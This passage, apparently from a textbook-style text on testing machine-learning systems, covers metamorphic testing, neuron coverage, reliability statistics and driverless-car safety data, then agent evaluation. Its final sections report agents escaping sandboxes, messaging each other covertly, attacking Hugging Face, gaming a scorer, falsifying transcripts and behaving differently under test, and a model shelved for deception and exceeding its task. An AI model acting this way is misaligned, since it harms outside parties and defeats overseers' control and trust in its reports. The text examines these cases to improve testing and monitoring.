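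A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A system that always tops yoghurt up to 80 tubs satisfies the relation every time, even if customers want 120 before a holiday. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured this weakness on tasks with known answers. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the test groups. The relation still held in most of those groups (27% of the total), so the tests missed nearly three quarters of the errors. In another 11% of all groups, the relation failed although the original answer was right, probably because the model made a mistake on the altered input.

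### Searching simulations for failures

Some failures occur only when rare events coincide. Suppose a lorry arrives a day late on 1% of nights at each store, and the temperature drops sharply on 2% of nights. When both happen, the network has already reordered the missing food, so two deliveries arrive just as demand for salads falls. If the events are independent, this happens on one store-night in 5,000. A random simulation of 1,000 store-nights has an 18% chance of including one, but a chain with 100 stores would have about seven a year.

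A search program finds such cases faster by repeatedly adjusting the simulated conditions in whichever direction increases the waste. Engineers have to choose what the search should maximise and which conditions are plausible. Without limits on the conditions, the program might find an implausible failure, such as one that occurs only when every lorry is late for a month.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied the same idea to individual inputs. They took several networks trained for the same task and searched for inputs on which the networks disagreed. If all of them classify an image x as class c, and Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to that class, the search picks one network j and changes x to increase

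Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x),

where λ₁ sets how strongly the search works against network j. Disagreement takes the place of an oracle, because at least one network must be wrong. On average, the program found such an input within a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly chose to turn left on a road image but chose to turn right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. The method cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

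The share of tests that fail in a search is not a failure rate, though people sometimes mistake it for one, because the search is designed to find failures. Engineers need a separate random sample to estimate how often a failure will occur. A later section explains how much confidence such a sample justifies.

### The component inside the whole system

A network's outputs can change the data it later receives, and a test on past records cannot show this effect. Suppose the large store sells an average of 40 salads a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the system orders the average of recent sales plus half a standard deviation. In the past, managers ordered enough that the store never ran out, so recorded sales equalled demand. On those records the system orders 45 salads, which last until closing on 69% of days, as the chain intended.

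After release, the store can never sell more than the system orders. On busy days it records 45 sales, however many people wanted a salad. This lowers both the average and the standard deviation of recorded sales, so the system orders 42 when it recalculates from its own records. The next two recalculations give 40 and then 39, and at 39 the salads last until closing on only 46% of days. Waste keeps falling, which makes the system look better on that measure.

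Engineers can find this loop with a simulation in which the system's orders determine later sales and stock. Many companies also run a new system in the background while people keep making the decisions. That would expose other problems, such as a database that records stock in cases when the network's input should be in single items, but it would miss the loop, because the data would still come from the managers' generous orders. A trial in a few stores would reveal the loop if the trial lasted long enough for the system to recalculate several times.

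### Neuron coverage

Testers also need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. For conventional software, they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. Code coverage is of little use for a network, which runs the same few lines for every input. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the units that make up the network.

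They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron n counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

coverage(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of all neurons. The formula printed in the *DeepXplore* paper has "for all x", but its algorithm counts a neuron that a single input has activated, and *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing, defines coverage that way too.

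Pei and colleagues presented neuron coverage as an estimate of how much of a network's logic the tests had explored. Their search included a term that rewarded inputs for activating new neurons, and it reached about 34% higher coverage than the same number of random inputs. They noted that high coverage alone might not expose many errors.

A faulty network can still reach 100% coverage of its hidden units. For example, a small network can compute the distance between two numbers by adding the outputs of two hidden units. With a threshold of zero, the input (5, 3) activates one unit and (3, 5) activates the other, so these two tests cover both. They also cover both units in a faulty version that subtracts one unit's output from the other's. Testers can distinguish the two versions only by checking the networks' outputs.

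Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage produces better tests. They took two standard methods for altering images to fool a network and added a term that pushes more neurons to activate. By varying its weight and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set, for each network, attack method and four thresholds, which gives 64 combinations:

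| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

When the weight given to activating neurons rose from 0 to 100,000, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 65% to 35%. In one set of images with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, raising neuron coverage led the network to classify 45% of the images as an 8.

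This is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising coverage, but weaker evidence about using coverage to describe ordinary test data, because every fault in the study came from a deliberate attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the measure useless.

### Newer ways to judge a test set

No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) collect the main alternatives in one program. Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input's activations differ from those of the training data. Input distribution coverage checks how many combinations of features the test inputs contain, and boundary coverage checks how well they explore the borders between classes. A mutation score measures how many planted faults the tests detect. Kao and colleagues cite interviews that suggest practitioners find such tools hard to use. Researchers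 have also applied coverage to language models that look up documents, though *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) acknowledges that coverage does not guarantee the absence of faults even in conventional software.

Some successors also have flaws. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023 based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so adding tests can lower the score. The measure's designers had proposed ignoring any test that does this, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10%.

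Kim and colleagues recommend judging these measures by whether they help find real or planted faults. They planted 101 faults in networks that classify small photographs, and the standard test set detected 44 of them. The grocery chain could do the same by training one network with the promotions column scrambled and another with some stock counted in cases, then checking whether both fail its tests.

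A mutation score also helps estimate how much passing the tests should raise confidence in a network. If the tests miss 57 of 101 planted faults, a faulty network has roughly a 56% chance of passing. If a sound network always passes, then passing multiplies the odds that the network is sound by only about 1.8. This estimate assumes that the planted faults resemble the ones engineers introduce by accident.

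Some measures are instead used to choose which examples people should label when labelling is expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods, including neuron coverage. Methods that selected varied inputs were better for estimating accuracy from a few labels than methods designed for that task. Inputs with the most uncertain predictions are useful for finding errors, but estimating accuracy from them makes a network look worse than it is.

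### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a high score on a clean test set leaves much of a network's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

In a standard model of epidemics, different parameter values can fit the same early data but lead to very different predictions. An outbreak at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, as do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit early case numbers equally well. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 5% with the second. A program that fits the model to early data may return either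 pair, depending on where its search starts.

To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained each network several times with the same data and code. Usually they changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. They confirmed that the models scored almost equally on ordinary test data, then stress-tested them.

Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. Any two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

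In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores on the ordinary test ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured how closely the models' associations between occupations and gender matched American employment figures. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to the models' test scores.

The size of the effect varied. On brightened images, the standard deviation across the 50 classifiers was only 0.3 points, and most of the differences between skin types in the dermatology study could have been due to chance. But D'Amour and colleagues expect they underestimated the problem, because they varied little besides the seed.

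These results make a test score weaker evidence of how a network will behave in use. The grocery chain might train ten networks that all reach 96% availability on past data, of which four treat a full shelf as a sign of high demand. The score can't distinguish those four from the other six. A metamorphic test can help, but its result applies only to the network tested, so if the chain retrains every month, it has to repeat the stress tests every month. It also needs several kinds of stress test, because D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one was often a poor predictor of success on another.

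Because trained networks vary, the chain can also train several and choose one that passes. This need not reduce accuracy. One of the study's models predicted kidney injury partly from the time of day at which hospitals took measurements, a pattern that could change with the staff rota. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day predicted equally well on ordinary data.

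### Side effects in the results

Tests can reveal a side effect only if somebody records it or something closely related to it. The chain's tests can detect wasted food, oversized deliveries and empty shelves in small stores, because its records contain the relevant figures. Suppose it compares two versions of its system:

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average availability | 96% | 96% |
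| Highest waste in any store | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Largest delivery | 470 cases | 465 cases |
| Largest weekly change in a supplier's orders | 18% | 17% |

Version B wastes less because it moves many salad orders to Monday, so that the salads arrive fresh for the busiest days of the week. To fill those orders, farm workers have to pick on Sundays. The rule that protects suppliers is not triggered, because each supplier's weekly total stays steady. The table shows the lower waste but not the harm to farm workers, so Version B seems better and the chain has a reason to choose it.

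The engineers could still find a clue by comparing the two versions' orders. If versions with equal scores behave very differently, the requirements do not specify that behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues compared 20 of their language models this way, and the largest pattern in the disagreements involved stereotypes, such as whether "woman" and "mechanic" contradict each other. They had already chosen sentences about gender and work, so the comparison alone did not reveal the topic. At the chain, a comparison would show that the two versions order on different days of the week. A program would not flag that difference as harmful, but a buyer who knows the farms might.

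## How much confidence a clean test record justifies

Suppose the grocery chain simulates 3,000 store-nights (one store on one night), and the system never exceeds the 480-case limit. The engineers can calculate an upper bound on how often it is likely to exceed the limit, but they can't conclude that it never will.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails a test. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of failing another, the probability of passing all n is

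(1 − p)ⁿ.

Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p that would give a clean record a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000. A bound of one in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean tests at 95% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%.

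*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People easily misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what the engineers knew before testing.

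A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.001 to about 0.0016. A system can also meet the requirement and still fail the trial. If it averages one failure in 10,000 uses, it has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row. To have a 90% chance, it must average no more than about one failure in 285,000 uses.

### Software that must almost never fail

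A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

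In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a system with a one in 10⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

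Testing takes much less time for a program that rarely has to act but runs quickly in a test. If the program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.32 years. An ordering system that runs once a night is closer to this case than to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one removes less of the risk.

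Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data could also share errors.

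*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the level of reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Readers of the 1993 papers had often taken them to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt may be whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure.

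### How far a driverless car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied similar calculations to cars. They took the American rates for human drivers in 2013 and asked how many miles a driverless fleet would need:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
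|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

At the mileages in the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before release, developers could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test-driving alone.

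Driverless taxis have since driven about as far as the smallest of the figures for deaths. Waymo, the largest operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The 95% upper bound for three crashes over that distance is about 0.029 per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.21 for human drivers. This is strong evidence of an improvement. Gathering it took far fewer miles than the last row of the table might suggest because the improvement is much larger than 20%.

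The record provides less evidence about deaths, which Waymo's comparison combines with serious injuries. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely establish that the cars are no worse. Waymo also collected these miles while running a taxi service. It calls the data retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

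An independent study also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Researchers had to judge from descriptions of Waymo's crashes which ones to include. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure.

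### What engineers know before testing

The rule of three ignores everything except the test record. Bayesian methods combine that record with earlier evidence. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that a system has no faults, and suppose that a faulty system would fail each test with probability p. After n clean tests, the probability that it has no faults is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

A fault-free system always passes, while a faulty one passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a clean record multiplies the odds of a fault-free system by 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001, the result depends heavily on θ:

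| θ before testing | After 1,000 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 5,140 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2,943 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 747 |

Testing gives much weaker assurance to an observer with no prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini show that such an observer, after seeing a program run for t hours without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of another t failure-free hours.

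The formula needs a value for p, which nobody knows. If a faulty system fails only once in 10,000 tests, 3,000 clean tests raise θ from 0.5 to just 0.57. A full Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but engineers can rarely justify such a prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they have to specify only part of it. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then uses the prior consistent with that part that gives the least confidence in the claim.

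For example, suppose engineers can justify a 50% probability that a system has no faults, and they want to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, the other 50% falls on a failure rate just above one in 1,000, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during testing and a lower one would satisfy the claim. With p set to 0.001, the formula above gives at least 95% confidence in the claim after 3,000 clean tests, whatever the true distribution of failure rates among faulty systems.

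Engineers can seldom expect a learned component to be free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Engineers can instead start from their confidence that the component meets a target failure rate. Suppose they are 80% confident that a network fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and they want to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. In the worst case, the network fails exactly once in 10,000 uses if it meets the target, and just over once in 1,000 if it does not. About 1,730 tests without a failure then raise their confidence in the claim to 95%.

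Clean tests can guarantee added confidence only if the claimed limit on the failure rate is looser than the target. If the engineers are 80% confident that the rate is at most one in 1,000 and want to claim exactly that, no number of clean tests can guarantee more than 80% confidence. The rate could be exactly one in 1,000 or slightly higher, and testing can't distinguish the two.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that high prior confidence could reduce the test miles a driverless car needs to a feasible number. But that prior confidence also needs evidence. A researcher who helped develop this approach warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

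Proofs and good engineering practice contribute to the prior. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that practices for preventing and removing bugs are evidence that a system may have none, but do not directly show how often a remaining bug would cause a failure. In the formula, such evidence raises θ and leaves p unchanged.

A network can have a separate θ for each requirement. A proof that orders never exceed 480 cases brings θ for that limit close to 1, with some allowance for the chance that the proof does not hold for the running system. It does nothing for the limit on waste. Evidence from past projects raises θ more slowly. If a team has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project a probability of success of

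(n + 1)/(n + 2),

starting from ignorance. Eight successes give 90%, provided that the new project resembles the old ones.

### Harm that the tests miss

So far, every failure has counted as one that the tests would notice. Side effects are often harder to notice. Suppose that a system causes a harmful event with probability h on each use, and that the tests notice a fraction d of these events. A clean record then limits only the harm that the tests can notice, so the rule of three gives

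dh ≤ 3/n, and therefore h ≤ 3/(nd).

For 3,000 clean tests:

| Fraction of harmful events noticed | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | none |

At the grocery chain, d is zero for the Sunday work on suppliers' farms, because no test records when people pick the salads. Three million clean tests would provide no more evidence about that work than 3,000. If the chain asked the farms about their working hours and learned of half the harmful cases (d = 0.5), the same 3,000 tests would support a bound of 0.002. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the bound as much as running five times as many tests.

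In the Bayesian formula, dp likewise replaces p. Starting from θ = 0.5 and p = 0.001, 3,000 clean tests raise the probability that the system is harmless to 0.95 if d is 1, but only to 0.57 if d is 0.1. If d is zero, the probability stays at 0.5, and all the confidence comes from evidence gathered before the tests.

Engineers can estimate d for harms they know about by planting examples. They might include 50 orders in the simulated nights that would cause unpaid overtime, then count how many the tests flag. If the tests flag five, the best estimate of d is 0.1, but with so few examples it could plausibly be as low as 0.04. Using 0.04 would raise the bound to 0.025. Confidence in the bound would also fall to 90%, because the estimate of d and the clean record each have a 5% chance of being misleading.

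Records can also omit details of the failures that tests detect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. If the log gave only the total of four failures, an assessor would not know how many of them were missed dangers, and the 95% bound on the rate of missed dangers could be anywhere from 0.00006 to 0.00018. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse records even when they try to use them cautiously.

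Their example also shows why failures can be hard to count. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that does not prove braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound of 3/n assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can fail without any sign of it in the test record.

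Tests that depend on each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the chain's 3,000 store-nights come from 100 stores on the same 30 nights. The bound would be 0.001 if the stores' results varied independently, but 0.095 if the weather determined every result, because all the stores would then pass or fail together and the chain would in effect have only 30 tests. The correct bound probably lies between these two. A car's monitor has a similar problem, because at ten decisions a second it makes 50,000 decisions in less than an hour and a half, many of them about nearly identical scenes.

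*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends conservative Bayesian inference to cover doubt about whether tests are independent. In its model of driverless cars, confidence in a reliability bound can approach certainty even after some failures. Scattered failures may help because they suggest that the tests vary, whereas a long clean run could come from tests that repeat each other.

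The tests must also contain the same mix of conditions as real use. If no condition is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the bound becomes 3w/n. For example, if heatwaves make up 1% of the chain's tests but 4% of real nights, w is 4 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.004. If the tests leave out a condition that makes up 2% of real nights, the system could fail on all of those nights, so the bound rises to about 0.021.

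Distribution shift can therefore invalidate the figure even if the system has never failed a test. The National Academies warn that many systems will meet new kinds of objects and events even within their operational domain, so some conditions will always be missing from the tests. The results of the IIHS study can't simply be extended to freeways, because the driverless cars in the study did not use them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways.

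Changes to the system are harder to allow for. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the operating environment potentially invalidates earlier experience. Waymo's 271 million miles span many such changes, including new cities and airport routes, so their safety record is an average over a series of systems. The current version could be better or worse than that average.

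Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, so engineers cannot correct a fault and resume the count of clean tests where it stopped. They have to restart the count at zero unless they have an argument that connects the old version to the new one, in which case some of the evidence carries over. For example, if engineers were 95% confident in the old version and are 90% confident that the new one is at least as reliable, they can be at least 85% confident in the new one.

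The grocery chain retrains its network every month. Its 100 stores provide about 3,000 store-nights in that time, so even if all of them were independent and clean, the chain could bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 only by the time it replaced the network.

A company can also limit the harm while it collects evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe research on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases a driverless car in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to justify the next. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts from ignorance and sees 1,900 hours without a failure can be 95% confident of no failure for only the next 100 hours. Stronger initial evidence allows larger steps, but the company still needs to find out about any harm at one stage before it moves to the next.

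## Testing general-purpose models and agents before release

The grocery chain's network does one task, turning a night's records into orders. Suppose the chain also wants an agent to answer suppliers' emails, check their contracts and correct orders in the database. An agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing its own actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Most of the methods described so far would work less well on this agent than on the network.

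General-purpose agents are hard to verify partly because their tasks have no fixed boundary. Suppliers can write anything to a purchasing agent and attach any document, so engineers can't divide its operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios. The rule of three applies only if the tests have the same mix of conditions as real use, and nobody knows that mix for a product whose users keep finding new uses for it. Engineers also can't write a complete specification, because "do what a sensible buyer would do" has no formula and any list of forbidden actions will leave some out. Language models are far too large for current verifiers to prove much about them, but engineers can still prove properties of the conventional software around the model, for example that the agent's account cannot change payroll records.

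An agent can send real emails during a test, whereas a forecasting network only writes numbers to a file. Risk also accumulates over an agent's many steps. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding what the user authorised, the agent has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a 200-step task.

### What developers test instead

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company does this to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they will need. Success proves that a model has the skill, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because a different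 prompt or more computing time might have led to success.

A release threshold connects such results to a decision. The developer defines capability levels in advance and states which safeguards a model must have at each level. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, it called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considers the original version of the Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Developers may therefore have to rewrite a threshold just as a model reaches it, when they have the most to gain from loosening it.

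Behavioural tests measure what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes a test of whether an agent exceeds its authority. The tester gives the agent permission for a narrow task, such as summarising a contract in one folder, and plants invented records in nearby locations that are outside the task but that the user can sometimes open. The tester also uses ambiguous instructions and misleading file names to tempt the agent to look further. The agent passes if it asks for approval before going outside the folder. The tester can determine the result from the logs, without judging whether the agent's reply sounds trustworthy. A test for deception can similarly compare an agent's report of its work with a record of what it did.

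In red-teaming, people or other models look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Like automated searches for failures in simulations, red-teaming finds problems faster than random testing but doesn't estimate how often they will occur in use.

Developers also bring in outside evaluators, whom OpenAI describes as a protection against self-confirmation. In September 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing comes too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company during development, and that it reveals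 little about the company's monitoring and procedures, on which many of the risks depend.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but after its own tests it confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. People had expected a major improvement at tasks done without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Exceeding authority matters most in such tasks because nobody is watching each step.

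The decision shows that these tests can fail a model OpenAI wanted to sell, so when another model passes, the result gives some information about it. How much depends on how many deceptive models would pass, which cannot be determined from one rejection. OpenAI also set the passing standard and judged the result itself.

Shelving a model removes the risk to customers, but staff may still run it inside the company. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

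### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started ExploitGym runs that launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another. They also found security flaws that let them reach the internet.

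METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Three outside researchers carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

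No person directed the attack, and both accounts attribute it partly to the design of the test. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include.

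Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

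This was reward hacking with a side effect. The score depended only on the flag, so Hugging Face's servers counted for nothing, like the vase in the robot's path. A clearer instruction might not have prevented the harm, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. The first message on the agents' message board dates from a training run in May, and later that month an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet. The people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know that this was significant. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the board, and allowed the evaluations to resume. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own tests until five days after Hugging Face had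 spotted and stopped it, as Taylor notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI testing centre, cites disclosures that systems from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, hacked outside systems during testing. The Reuters headlines he links to refer to three companies in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. Three developers reported such cases in about two weeks, so the fault probably lies in how the industry tests agents, and not just in one company's mistakes.

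### Safer test environments

The first precaution is to treat a test of a capable agent as a use of the system, with its own hazards. A hazard analysis of ExploitGym could start from the loss "damage to another company's computers" and arrive at the requirement that nothing an agent writes can leave its sandbox, even through a shared service. This requirement applies to conventional software, so engineers can state it precisely and may be able to prove parts of it, which they can't do for a requirement that the agent not want to leave.

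In response to the incident, OpenAI is now building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. It also quarantined the main model involved and delayed its most advanced training runs.

Testers can also change the tasks. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way out of difficult tasks as one of the causes, since its agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. Testers could confirm that each task has a solution, or let an agent report that it has found none. If agents have that option, an impossible task can test their honesty, because the correct answer is to admit failure.

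The records also need protection. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. The falsification it saw was all small in scale, but a record that an agent can edit is poor evidence of how the agent behaved. In October, METR called on developers to treat monitoring tools as security-critical. Monitoring also needs to be fast. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, eleven days after the second message board appeared. OpenAI says it is using much more computing power to monitor its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, so that it can intervene sooner.

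Shared messages also make the results weaker statistical evidence, because testing 1,200 agents that pass on each other's discoveries is closer to running a few large tests than to running 1,200 independent ones.

Testers who isolate an agent from the internet cannot see how it would behave with access. They can build an imitation of the internet, but any flaw in the imitation gives the model a clue that it is being tested.

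### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently there than it would in use. The Hugging Face agents wrote at length about how the scorer would judge them and acted on that reasoning, which OpenAI calls metagaming. It made their behaviour worse, but in a test before release the greater danger is that such reasoning makes a model's behaviour look better than it would be in use.

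Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated and overseen affected their behaviour. The same work found that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user instructed. This is a reason to expect the problem to persist, since training rewards whatever the grader approves.

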